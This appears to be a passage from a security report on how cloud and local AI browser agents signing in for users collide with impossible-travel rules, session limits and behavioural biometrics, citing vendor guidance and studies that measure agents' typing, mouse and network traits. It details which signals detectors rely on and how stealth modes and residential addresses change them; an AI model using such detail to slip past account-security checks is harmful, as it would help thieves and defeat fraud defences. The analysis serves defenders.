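A cloud agent may also be close to its user. Amsterdam is about 360 km from London, too near to trigger Elastic's or Datadog's rule at any speed. Frankfurt is about 640 km away, so Elastic's rule would raise an alert only if the second login came within 48 minutes of the first, and Datadog's only within 38 minutes. Other checks can still treat the data-centre address as suspicious. Microsoft's "unfamiliar sign-in properties" detection runs during the sign-in and compares the network, location, device and browser with the user's past sign-ins,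 so it could lead to a step-up check even when the travel rules raise no alert. Manus' *What is Cloud Browser?*, a help page from another agent provider, warns that its data-centre addresses may lead to extra verification and more frequent login challenges.

The last case is an agent that resumes a saved session, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does. Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser* describes how the company stores login cookies in encrypted files and loads them into a new remote browser for the next task. The agent doesn't need a new interactive sign-in, so Elastic's rule has nothing to compare, however far away the browser is.

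A resumed session could still trigger rules that check activity as well as logins. Microsoft's impossible travel detection can compare two actions within a single session, so it could raise an alert if the system treats the agent's address as a real location. Microsoft also has an "anomalous token" detection, which looks for signs that someone has copied the credential that keeps a session open, such as its use from an unfamiliar place. A saved session resumed on a new machine could show the same signs. Microsoft warns that this detection is more likely than normal to be wrong at low and medium risk levels.

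With Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, the user signs in once and Anthropic's servers make all later requests. In Anthropic's tests, Entra treated those requests as coming from Anthropic's IP addresses, wherever the user was. An employer that allows access only from the office network would therefore block the connector for everyone, even though the requests would not trigger Elastic's travel rule.

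### There and back again

The user often keeps working after the agent logs in. In the London example, the user might open another work application at 9:25 and have to sign in again. The account would then appear to have moved from London to Virginia and back in 25 minutes.

For this situation, Elastic's rule also calculates the distance between the user's actual first and last sign-ins, which here is zero because both were in London, while the main calculation gives 5,900 km in ten minutes. The second distance doesn't affect whether the rule raises an alert, but it helps the analyst who investigates. According to Elastic's notes, a large distance in the main calculation with a small one in the second is typical of a phishing kit that places itself between the victim and the real website.

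A relay phishing kit shows the victim a copy of the login page, passes the password and security code to the real service, and keeps the resulting session. The service records a successful sign-in from the kit's server while the victim keeps working from home. When a user signs in through a cloud agent's form, a remote computer also submits the password and code and keeps the session, but with the user's consent. Because both sign-ins work the same way, measuring distance more precisely would not tell them apart.

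Some guidance treats impossible travel as near-proof of account theft. Modern Treasury's *SIEM detection with DataDog*, written for customers of a payments software company, gives the example of a user who is active in New York, then London, then New York again within an hour, and concludes that someone in London has hijacked the account. That inference was reasonable when the main alternative explanation was a VPN, but it is less safe when the account's owner uses a cloud agent.

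Elastic's guide next tells analysts to compare the browsers and operating systems in the two places, because an attacker's almost always differ from the user's. A cloud agent's usually differ too, so this check would not clear the agent either. A more useful step, which the guide also recommends, is to check which applications the distant login opened and whether the account then gained a new recovery method or a new phone for security codes. An agent sent to fetch an invoice has no reason to add either. The guide also recommends asking the user, which should settle most cases. If the analyst cannot explain the pattern, Elastic advises ending all the user's sessions and resetting the password, which would interrupt both the agent and its owner.

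### Do ordinary users sign in from data centres?

Elastic's guide has the analyst check who operates the network behind each unfamiliar sign-in. It treats interactive sign-ins from hosting providers as highly suspicious because "legitimate end users do not typically egress through those networks".

This is probably still true of people who operate their accounts themselves. The main exception, which Elastic acknowledges, is employees who work on a remote desktop in Amazon's cloud or a similar service. Elastic suggests exempting only the specific network their employer uses, because attackers rent machines in the same clouds.

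Cloud agents weaken the assumption in two ways. Some honest logins now come from hosting addresses, which ChatGPT Agent mostly uses, and automated logins can come from residential addresses instead. The same agent can do either, depending on its settings. When Fayolle and colleagues tested the cloud version of Browser Use, 98% of its addresses had a hosting label in stealth mode, which is supposed to make it harder to detect, compared with almost none in standard mode.

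How much the first problem matters depends on how many employees use agents. Suppose a company gets only two sign-ins a year from hosting networks, and both are account takeovers. Every such sign-in is worth a phone call. If 50 employees then each have a cloud agent sign in once a week, the company gains 2,600 legitimate sign-ins a year, and only about 1 in 1,300 sign-ins from hosting networks is a takeover. These numbers are invented, but a fairly small number of agents would be enough to spoil a signal that was useful because it was rare.

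Microsoft's impossible-travel detection makes nearly the opposite choice from Elastic. assafyatziv writes that the system leaves addresses belonging to VPN services or cloud providers out of the travel calculation because they don't represent a physical location. This seems more sensible for an agent in a data centre, since the distance between London and a server in Virginia doesn't show where the user is. But the travel check then doesn't help against a thief in the same data centre, so other checks have to catch them.

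The approach works less well for agents with residential addresses, which look like home connections in a location database. A French user whose agent connects through a house in Texas would appear to be in two countries at once, and the address would not be listed under a cloud provider's name that could explain why. Under Microsoft's system, an agent that openly uses a data centre could therefore cause fewer travel alerts than one that tries to look like a home user.

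### False alarms and missing measurements

Impossible-travel checks were known for false alarms before AI agents arrived. VPNs are the best-known cause. assafyatziv describes an employee whose laptop connects to Microsoft 365 directly from home but to GitHub through a company VPN in another country, while the employee's phone switches between home Wi-Fi and the mobile network. Mobile carriers can route traffic through a distant regional hub, so a phone may appear to be hundreds of kilometres from its owner. Remote desktops, like cloud agents, trigger false alarms because the service receives the remote machine's address.

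Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* adds the case of a passenger whose phone seems to stay connected to the office network during a flight. When the phone reconnects at the destination, the journey appears to have taken almost no time. According to the guide, the system ignores an apparent journey if the addresses at both ends are marked as safe, but if only one is, the check runs as usual. So an employer that marked an agent's address as safe could still get alerts about employees who work from home.

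Two reports are closer to the case of agents because they involve software that acts for users. Anycloud's *ACB 365 cause multiple warnings about impossible travel activity* concerns a backup service that connects to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts from its own servers. These connections produced impossible-travel warnings about the users whose data it was copying, and Anycloud told customers to register a dozen of its IP addresses with Microsoft's security software. In *Microsoft Defender Impossible Travel Activity* (Mora, 2026), a customer reports alerts about travel between the United States and Mexico after employees opened a file in SharePoint and then in OneDrive. The diagnosis was that the Mexican addresses belonged to Microsoft. If that is right, excluding cloud providers' addresses doesn't always work, even when the provider runs the check.

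None of these sources gives a false alarm rate. The closest is assafyatziv's statement that Microsoft cut false alarms by almost 75%, partly by ignoring failed logins and VPNs. The starting number isn't given, so this could mean a fall from 400 a day to about 100, or from four a day to one. The figure also dates from 2022, before people had cloud agents that could sign in for them.

Vendors rate the severity of these alerts differently, which suggests that some trust them more than others. Elastic rates its alert high severity, with a risk score of 73 out of 100. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible travel by a cloud identity* rates a similar detection as informational, or low if the account itself is unusual, even after 30 days of training. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Palo Alto's looks at activity in cloud computing accounts while Elastic's looks at sign-ins to Entra, but the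 gap in ratings is wide for checks built on the same idea.

There also seem to be no documented cases of an AI agent causing a travel alert. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Agent cannot login to google*, a few users complain that Google refuses their agent's login. One of them blames bot detection, and nobody mentions a travel alert. The expectation that cloud agents will set off these alerts is therefore based on the published rules and on measurements of where agents connect from. By the arithmetic, the London example would almost certainly trigger Elastic's rule. It is much less clear how often real users and their agents sign in close enough together in time to set off an alert. An employer could find out by having a few employees sign in through a cloud agent at different times of day and counting the alerts.

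## Limits on simultaneous sessions

A concurrent-session limit caps how many sessions one account can have open at the same time. Unlike an impossible-travel check, it doesn't depend on where the logins came from. A cloud agent's browser usually needs its own session, which counts toward the limit along with the sessions on the owner's laptop and phone.

Other controls sound similar but count different things. The last column of the table assumes that the owner is signed in on a laptop and a phone while one cloud browser works through ten tasks.

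| Control | What the service counts | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent-session limit | Sessions open at the same moment | 3 |
| Request-rate limit | Requests per minute or hour | Possibly very high, since all ten tasks load pages |
| Registered-device limit | Devices on file, signed in or not | 3, if the service registers the cloud browser as a device |
| Alert on unusual simultaneous use | Open sessions, compared with the account's norm | 3, against a usual 2 |

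A fast agent could therefore exceed a rate limit while staying well within the session limit.

### NIST's control and OWASP's change of mind

The best-known session limit is control AC-10 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems. AC-10 requires each organisation to set its own maximum number of concurrent sessions for each account or type of account. STIGViewer's *Concurrent Session Control* lists it as a control for high-impact systems, so many services don't have to adopt it.

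FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, allows three simultaneous sessions for privileged access, such as an administrator's, and two for other access at its High level, according to Cloudaware's *AC-10 Concurrent Session Control (H)*. An ordinary user logged in on a laptop and a phone would already be at the two-session limit, leaving no session for an agent.

AC-10 doesn't mention agents, but under the catalogue's control on ending sessions, a session begins whenever a user "or process acting on behalf of a user" accesses the system, so an agent's session should count towards its owner's limit. AC-10 doesn't cover one person using several accounts, so if an employer gave an agent its own account, the agent's sessions would count separately from the person's.

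The US Defense Department's version of the rule, STIGViewer's *The application must provide a capability to limit the number of logon* (2025), justifies the limit as protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overloads a system until others can't use it. Agents weaken this justification somewhat, because ten tasks in one session can load a server about as heavily as ten sessions with one task each. A rate limit would protect against overload better.

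The case for session limits as a defence against account takeover is weaker still. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers, used to require them at all three security levels of its verification standard, in *3.16 Does not permit duplicate concurrent user sessions from different machines*. G5 Cyber Security's *Control Objective*, a copy of the session chapter from version 4.0 of the standard, calls blocking simultaneous sessions "no longer appropriate". People now have many devices, and under most limits the last person to log in, often the attacker, keeps the account. OWASP's *V7*, the session chapter of version 5.0, requires services only to document how many sessions an account may have and what happens at the maximum.

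OWASP's guidance is not entirely consistent, though. Y-Security's *Testing for Concurrent Sessions* (2024), a copy of a page from OWASP's testing guide, accepts that simultaneous sessions aren't harmful in themselves. It still recommends limiting them and ending earlier sessions when an account exceeds the limit, which is the design version 4.0 of the standard warned about.

### What the service counts

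A session cookie usually contains a random session ID, and the service keeps a record of which IDs are still valid. A simple limit counts the valid IDs for the account. All tabs and windows of a browser share its cookies (OWASP, *Session Management Cheat Sheet*), so twenty tabs can count as one session. A local agent in the owner's everyday browser adds nothing to the count, but a cloud browser that stays signed in between tasks, like ChatGPT Work's, adds one session.

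Cloud browser providers also call each remote browser they start a "session", which is different from a website's session. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) describes a feature that lets a customer log in to a website once, save the cookies in a profile and start several remote browsers from it at the same time. In Browser Use's example of the same approach, three tasks in one account run in parallel to export a report, list the members of a team and look up the billing plan. AWS and Browser Use would each call this several sessions, but the website receives the same session ID from all the browsers, so a simple count would show one.

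Browsers that share a session can also be logged out for reasons unrelated to the limit. According to AWS's *Using browser profiles*, browsers started from one profile run independently, and changes in one don't carry over to the others. Version 5.0 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard requires a service to issue a new session ID and cancel the old one whenever a user re-authenticates. If a user re-entered the password in one of ten such browsers, the other nine would still hold the cancelled ID, and the site would log them out. Some sites also replace session IDs on a timer, which could have the same effect after a short grace period.

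The cheat sheet also recommends tying each session ID to traits such as the network address and browser name, and treating a change during the session as a likely sign of hijacking. Parallel browsers with different addresses would fail that check. This could easily happen with the cloud version of Browser Use, whose network often changes between visits.

### An example with a limit of three

Suppose a service allows three sessions per account and counts them by session ID. If the owner is signed in on a laptop and a phone, there is room for one agent browser.

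| How the agents work | Total sessions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent in the laptop's usual browser | 2 | Yes |
| One cloud browser, one task | 3 | Yes |
| One cloud browser, ten tasks | 3 | Yes |
| Ten cloud browsers started from one saved login | 3 | Yes, though other checks may stop them |
| Two cloud browsers, each with its own login | 4 | No |
| Ten cloud browsers, each with its own login | 12 | No |

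Services differ in how they handle a fourth login. If the service refuses it, the second agent can't start its task and the owner stays signed in everywhere, but the owner can't sign in on a new tablet either. A thief with the right password would also be kept out, but only while every session is taken. Okta, which sells login software to organisations, gives the everyday example of someone who can't open their email on a phone because they are still signed in at their workstation.

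If the service ends the oldest session instead, the second agent gets in and the laptop is logged out. Signing in again on the laptop logs out the phone, and signing in again on the phone logs out the first agent. With four browsers in regular use and only three sessions allowed, this can go on indefinitely, and each new agent login may trigger a step-up check. Unexpected logouts can alert an owner to an intruder, but an owner whose agents regularly cause them will probably stop paying attention.

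Another option in the cheat sheet is to ask the user which session should stay open. The question can appear in the old session, the new one or both. If it appeared only in the new session, it would go to the agent or the thief, so showing it on a device the owner already uses seems safer.

Even a single agent that works on one task at a time can exceed the limit if it logs in afresh for every task, as Browser Use would with its default settings. Closing a remote browser doesn't necessarily tell the website that the session is over, so the old session may count until it expires. On average,

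open agent sessions = logins per day × days each session lasts

If an agent logs in once a day and each session lasts 30 days, the account would accumulate about 30 agent sessions without a limit. If sessions expired after 30 minutes of inactivity, the average number open at once would be close to zero. Version 4.0 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard allows the 30-day interval at its lowest security level. At the middle level, it calls for the 30-minute timeout or a new login every 12 hours.

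Under the limit of three, the long-lasting sessions could soon sign the owner out. Suppose the owner signs in on the laptop and then the phone on Sunday, and the agent makes a new login every day from Monday. If the service ends the oldest session first, Tuesday's login signs out the laptop and Wednesday's signs out the phone. All three remaining sessions then belong to agent browsers, at least two of which have probably shut down.

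### Do agents hit these limits in practice?

There is little direct evidence that limits on simultaneous sessions affect AI agents. The closest is a warning from Browserbase, which provides cloud browsers for automated work. It advises customers not to use one saved login in several browsers at once because sites may force a logout, but it doesn't name any sites or say how often this happens.

A session limit may not be the cause of the problem Browserbase calls "simultaneous logins". Browsers started from one saved login should share a session ID, so a simple count of sessions wouldn't rise. A cancelled ID, or one ID in use from two addresses, seems a more likely cause. AWS and Browser Use promote starting several browsers from one saved login as a way to run tasks in parallel, so presumably at least some sites tolerate it.

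None of the obstacles in the ChatGPT Work trials looked like a session limit. One remote browser adds only one session, so it would rarely reach a limit by itself. It is also unclear how many consumer sites have such limits.

Running ten tasks in one browser session would stay within a session limit, but the agents might not be able to finish them. In the forum thread *Browser should be agent session-specific*, a support reply confirms that agents in the coding tool Cursor share one browser and can interfere with each other when they run in parallel. The suggested workaround is to let only one agent use the browser at a time.

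### Alerts and session lists

A service can also watch for unusual numbers of simultaneous sessions without setting a maximum. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists "more simultaneous logins than usual" among the reasons for an alert. The wording suggests that OpenAI compares logins with the account's own history, though it doesn't publish a threshold. An owner who normally has two sessions might get an alert after adding two or three agent browsers, while someone who always has six might not.

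OpenAI says the alerts are often cautionary and don't necessarily indicate wrongdoing, but they can restrict access to some features. Account sharing can also trigger them. If restrictions persist, OpenAI suggests turning off automation tools and using a single trusted device and network, which for some users would mean stopping the agent.

An owner who gets such an alert needs to know which sessions are open. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a list of them in the account's security settings. Each row may show the device or browser, the OpenAI product, an approximate location, the sign-in time and whether the device is trusted. The owner can log out one session or all of them, although logging out everywhere may take up to 30 minutes.

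Suppose a shop shows a similar list to the London user from the previous section, whose agent runs in Virginia. The rows are invented.

| Browser | Location | Signed in |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | London | Today, 9:00 |
| Safari on iPhone | London | 12 November |
| Chrome on Linux | Virginia | Today, 9:10 |
| Chrome on Linux | Virginia | Today, 14:32 |

The owner remembers signing the agent in at ten past nine, so the third row is probably the agent. The fourth could be the same agent logging in again for another task, or a thief using the same provider. The owner can't tell which from the browser and location, because the provider's machines may all look alike. The time is more useful, because if the provider keeps a history of the agent's tasks, the owner can check whether one started at 14:32.

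But the sign-in time doesn't always help. A relay phishing kit opens its session when the victim types the password, so the intruder's row can match a login the owner remembers. An agent that logs in several times a day produces more sign-in times than most people will check. The cheat sheet recommends recording how long each session has been idle, which could reveal activity at an hour when the agent had no work. OpenAI's description of its session list mentions only the sign-in time.

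Some access doesn't appear as a separate row in a session list. A local agent in the owner's browser uses the owner's session, so logging it out would log the owner out as well. A thief who copies a live session's cookie may not create a new row either. OpenAI's list omits connected apps, third-party app sessions, Codex CLI (OpenAI's command-line coding agent) and recently ended sessions, so an intruder who has already logged out would not appear. Accounts linked to an employer's single sign-on don't have the list.

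NIST's catalogue has a simpler control, AC-9, which shows users the date and time of their last login whenever they log in. Agents can undermine this too. If an intruder logs in at noon and the agent logs in at one o'clock, the notice about the noon login appears in the agent's browser. When the owner logs in at two, the notice shows only the agent's login at one.

An owner who can't identify a session in the list should probably log it out. If it was the agent's, the agent will need another sign-in and perhaps a code from the owner's phone. If it belonged to a thief who knows the password, the owner also has to change the password, or the thief can log in again.

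## Behavioural biometrics

A session list shows which browsers are logged in to an account, but not who is operating them. Behavioural biometrics might show this, because people differ in how they type, scroll and move the mouse. A service can use these patterns to judge whether the operator is human, or whether it is the same person as before. A thief who types in a stolen password by hand should fail only the second test. The account holder's agent fails both because it isn't human, even though it has permission to use the account.

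The studies of AI agents published so far mostly address the first question, whereas account security depends more on the second.

### From key presses to a profile

A script on the page records the time whenever a key goes down or comes up. Software uses these times to calculate how long the user holds each key and how long they wait between releasing one key and pressing the next. It also measures the distance and duration of each burst of scrolling, and the shape and speed of each mouse movement. For example, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, a 2026 paper on bot defences, uses path efficiency, the straight-line distance divided by the length of the pointer's path. A pointer that travels 600 pixels to reach a button 480 pixels away has an efficiency of 0.8.

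The software then reduces the events to a few dozen numbers, called features, such as the mean and standard deviation of the hold times. To detect automation, it compares these features with typical values for people and programs. To recognise the account holder, it needs a profile built from that person's earlier sessions, and it raises an alert if the new session differs from it by more than a threshold.

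According to *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), the accuracy of a behavioural biometric system depends entirely on the quality of the profile, and injuries, stress or new habits can make the owner look unfamiliar. *LABBA* (2026) adds fatigue and device position to these causes. Behaviour seems fairly stable over longer periods. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a two-year study of 150,000 users by Crichton and colleagues, which found that people's behaviour changed slowly, over months, and that a user lost 78–85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a browsing session.

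*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.77% when people typed a password and 10.05% when they typed freely. An equal error rate of 3.77% means that, at one threshold, the system rejects 3.77% of genuine users and accepts 3.77% of impostors. With about seven takeovers per million logins, as in the Telenor data, the password check would catch nearly all seven but also raise about 37,700 false alarms. Typing rhythm is therefore more useful as one part of a risk score than as a reason to block someone.

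### Seven agents and 56 students

The most detailed comparison of agents with people comes from Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and replying to a forum thread. They tested seven agents: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet browser. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, split across the tasks. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

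From each session, the researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and 50 features of behaviour. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and had it label the rest as human or as one of the seven agents. They report its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of sessions given a label that really belong to it) with recall (the share of sessions in a class that the classifier finds):

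F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means no mistakes. The classifier scored 0.82 from browser fingerprints, 0.9994 from behaviour and 1.0000 from both together.

The mistakes behind the 0.82 mostly came from confusing one agent with another. On the same Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but Wang and colleagues warn that this could easily happen outside the test. An agent running locally in the account holder's own browser should have the same fingerprint as the account holder, so behaviour is the main way to tell them apart.

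Typing showed some of the largest differences.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Mean time between keys | Mean hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key presses | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Manus | Key presses | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Skyvern | Key presses for the last 20 characters, the rest inserted at once | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field at once, but presses keys if told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
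| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None | 67 ms, for the shortcut |
| Atlas and Comet | Paste without Ctrl+V | None | None for the text |

At these averages, a student would take about 2.5 seconds to type a twelve-character password, Browser Use 0.18 seconds and Claude less than 0.02 seconds. The students also typed much less regularly, with a standard deviation of 79 ms in the time between keys, compared with at most 1 ms for any agent that typed with key presses.

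The students' mouse pointers moved continuously across the page, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Most agents also scrolled in shorter bursts than the students or jumped directly to the part of the page they needed, but ChatGPT Agent's scrolls were longer on average than the students'.

The researchers then turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent the agents back to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

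This comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on hundreds of visits by the same agents to the same site, while Cloudflare's controls had not. One of the two controls is also mainly for crawlers that collect pages. The test shows that a site owner can't rely on the free controls to stop agents, but it didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

### From the test site to a login page

A login page offers much less behaviour to measure than a full session. When Wang and colleagues gave the classifier only the first part of each session, its score from behaviour alone kept improving until that part was about three minutes long. With browser fingerprints added, the score levelled off at about one minute, which is still much longer than most people take to log in.

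Some of the most useful features would also be less useful at login. The most important behavioural feature in the combined classifier was whether the visitor pasted text. Few people paste their name into a flight booking, but many let a password manager fill in their password, which can leave no key presses. A service that treated missing key presses as a sign of an agent would flag some customers who use password managers.

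People who do very little on a page can also look like agents. Akamai reports that its classifier tended to misclassify people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. A login can be just as brief if the browser has already filled in the password and the person only clicks the login button.

The results also depended on the task. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its behavioural F1 score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser fingerprints brought the scores back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents were running on the same machines as in training. A bank couldn't assume a classifier trained on its payment pages would work on its login page.

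About 109 of the test sessions were human. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 3% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 30,000 people in a million. The students were also all undergraduates at one university, and someone who uses a screen reader or types with one finger may behave quite differently.

The study involved no account logins and didn't compare any agent with the profile of the person it was working for. The results are strong evidence that current agents don't behave like people, but they don't show that a service can tell an authorised agent from an unauthorised one.

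### Recognising the product, the model or the automation tool

Three other 2026 studies also used behaviour to identify agents, but each classified something different. Kang and colleagues tried to identify which agent was acting from both its network traffic and its actions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model behind the agent. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, sorted visitors into humans, agents and conventional bots.

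| Study | Automated sessions | Human sessions | Best F1 score from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 for each of 7 agents | 546, from 56 students | 0.9994 |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 for each of 6 agents and 3 crawlers | 30 people | 1.000 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 1,050 tasks for each of 14 models | None | 0.96, for the easiest model to recognise |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1,025 with Claude, plus simulated bots | 3,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | 1.000 for the agent class |

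Kang and colleagues had each visitor work through seven pages with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only under the mouse pointer. Their classifier's F1 score was 0.74 using the encrypted connection's settings, 0.79 using web request headers, 0.85 using request timing and 1.000 using behaviour. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same on the network, and the classifier could separate them reliably only by their behaviour.

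The perfect score includes no errors among 30 people, but with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could still be about 10%. Four of the six agents also skipped the last task in every run. The classifier's features included signs of which tasks the visitor had completed, so it may have partly learned to detect who finished the exercise.

The two studies found different typing behaviour in the same agents. In FP-Agent, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, Claude filled in fields without key presses unless told to type, and Skyvern pressed keys. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude typed character by character, and Skyvern entered text without pressing any keys. The studies used different versions and set-ups, so both can be right. But a detector based on one study would have had the wrong typing pattern for all three agents in the other.

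Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the harness, the software that shows the model a page and carries out its clicks. Their agents answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. Within one harness, a classifier identified the easiest model with an F1 score of 0.96 and the hardest with 0.45, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. When they trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

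The classifier's average score rose from 0.27 after ten events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The most informative features were the lengths of the pauses between actions and how much those lengths varied. Both may depend partly on the computers running the model.

Choudhary and colleagues included a login among their ten tasks, but it was on a public practice site, with no real account holder to compare the agent with. They trained four conventional detectors to distinguish humans from bots, then tested them on Claude's sessions. Three detectors each misclassified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers detected every agent session.

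The people in this study solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while Claude filled in forms, scrolled and read. That difference could have made human and agent sessions too easy to tell apart. To check, the researchers repeated the test with only the mouse features that both kinds of session had, and the classifiers still found every agent.

The classifier could identify every agent from the number of mouse movements per second and the variation in click duration. Both come from Playwright, the automation tool that controlled the browser, so they would presumably be the same whoever gave Claude the task. The researchers had expected long pauses for thought to reveal the agent, and Akamai does report typical gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse events, but the classifier didn't need the pauses.

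### When the owner types the password and the agent does the rest

Many delegated sessions include some human activity. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes how users of OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, could take control of its remote browser. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides shared sessions into stretches of human control and stretches of agent control. Unlike the researchers, a website has to infer where each stretch begins.

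Suppose a bank's customer types a twelve-character password in their own browser, then has a local agent write a 60-character message to customer service. If the customer types like the average student and the agent like Browser Use, the session contains 11 intervals of about 120 ms and 59 of about 5.3 ms:

(11 × 120 + 59 × 5.3) ÷ 70 ≈ 23 ms

An average of 23 ms resembles neither the customer nor the agent. The bank would do better to score the two parts separately, because it would then see a login that matches the customer's profile, followed by typing that doesn't match any human.

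A hijacked session can look the same. Many services check behaviour after login because a login check can't catch someone who takes over later. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) makes this point about fingerprint and face recognition, which confirm who is present at login but not who controls the session afterwards. Control of the customer's session has also changed, but with the customer's permission.

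The drift-monitoring system described earlier sends a user back to the password check when their typing changes suspiciously. Here, the agent's message would probably trigger it. The customer could retype the password and pass, but the agent's next message could trigger it again. If the customer had left the agent to work alone, the task would stop at the password check.

The bank may not even get a sample of the customer's typing at login.

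| Where the customer types the password | What the website can probably measure |
|---|---|
| In their own browser, which a local agent then uses | The customer's typing, then the agent's |
| In a cloud agent's sign-in form, like ChatGPT Work's | Only how the remote browser fills in the password |
| In a live view of the remote browser | The customer's key presses, perhaps with altered timing |

When the owner types their password into the sign-in form, their typing rhythm stays on the provider's page. The website would receive the right password but no evidence that the owner typed it.

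### Nothing to match

A behavioural profile describes how one person uses a keyboard and mouse. An agent's typing and mouse movements come from its software, so they contain almost no information about the person using it. In the version of Skyvern that Wang and colleagues tested, the code sets the time between key presses at 10 ms. The interval is the same whether the account's owner or a thief runs that version with the default settings.

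| Who operates the account | Looks human? | Matches the owner's profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, by hand | Yes | Usually |
| Thief, by hand | Yes | Usually not |
| Owner's agent | No | No |
| Thief's agent | No | No |

The profile is useful in the first two rows but can't separate the last two. If the agent pastes its text, there is no typing rhythm to compare. A service that ignores the missing measurement lets a thief's agent pass the check, but one that counts it as a mismatch also fails every customer's agent that pastes text.

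A service could add the agent's behaviour to the profile after the owner has approved a few sessions. This would have the same weakness as adding the provider's device fingerprint, because another customer's agent would match too.

Differences between tasks could make it even harder to tell an owner's agent from a thief's. FP-Agent's behavioural scores fell on unfamiliar tasks, so an owner's agent that normally downloads invoices might look strange the first time it changes a delivery address, while a thief's agent that downloaded invoices could look more familiar.

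Detecting an agent can still help identify takeovers while agents are rare. As a hypothetical example, if agents carried out 20% of takeovers but only 1% of legitimate sessions, detecting one would make a takeover about 20 times more likely, or about 140 in a million at Telenor's base rate. If agents later carried out 20% of legitimate sessions too, detecting one would not change the probability of a takeover.

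Nobody seems to have published the real proportions. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* says that no baseline yet exists for normal agent behaviour and that the data used to build today's fraud models don't include customers who use agents. FICO sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in describing older methods as inadequate, but its argument here is consistent with the academic evidence.

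### Vendors' claims

Several companies now sell agent detection to banks. Feedzai says its product can tell whether a person, an authorised agent or a possible fraudster controls a session. According to company figures reported in Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention*, banks found 44% more fraud in their highest-risk sessions without more false positives, made 6,000 fewer unnecessary checks per million logins, and sent 41% fewer codes by text message.

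These figures don't show how well Feedzai recognises agents, because they cover a package that also includes device recognition and network data, and the article doesn't say how many sessions involved agents. It also gives no baseline detection rate, so detecting 44% more fraud could mean catching 144 cases instead of 100 out of a total of 150, or out of 10,000. The 6,000 avoided checks are 0.6% of logins, but they could be most or only a few of a bank's unnecessary checks. Feedzai's chief product officer, Pedro Barata, told the publication that "Personal and malicious agents can look very similar".

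BioCatch, which sells behavioural biometrics to banks, says it can now detect agent traffic. It says it collects more than 3,000 data points on typing, mouse movement, touch and other signals, and analyses 18 billion sessions a month for 357 financial institutions. That much data should help it recognise common agents, but BioCatch gives no accuracy figure.

BioCatch's *Agentic AI is entering banking faster than your controls can adapt* warns that traditional fraud signals "go silent" when an agent acts for a customer. It proposes using the whole session to infer what the agent is trying to do, such as paying a bill or testing the bank's limits. This is sensible, but it comes too late for the login, and a thief's agent may also pay a bill.

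Biometric Update's *Digital trust under threat from advanced fraud, AI agents* reports that 80% of respondents to a BioCatch survey said an AI agent had already attacked their organisation. This figure warrants some caution because BioCatch also says that most banks can't recognise most agent activity in real time. Some respondents may have identified the agents afterwards, but others may have been guessing.

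No independent test of Feedzai's or BioCatch's agent detection seems to have been published. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* finds significant differences between five detection services, but one is Roundtable's own product and none is from Feedzai or BioCatch. The test by Wang and colleagues is independent but covers only Cloudflare's free controls, on a site without accounts. A test useful to a bank would have volunteers and their agents log in to real accounts, have other people's agents log in to the same accounts with the volunteers' permission, and report how often the product confused the two groups.

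## Telling a delegated login from a stolen one

Behavioural biometrics can show that a program is operating an account, but not whom the program is working for. The other login checks have the same gap. Part of the difficulty is that a check ends in a single decision about the login, which depends on four separate facts:

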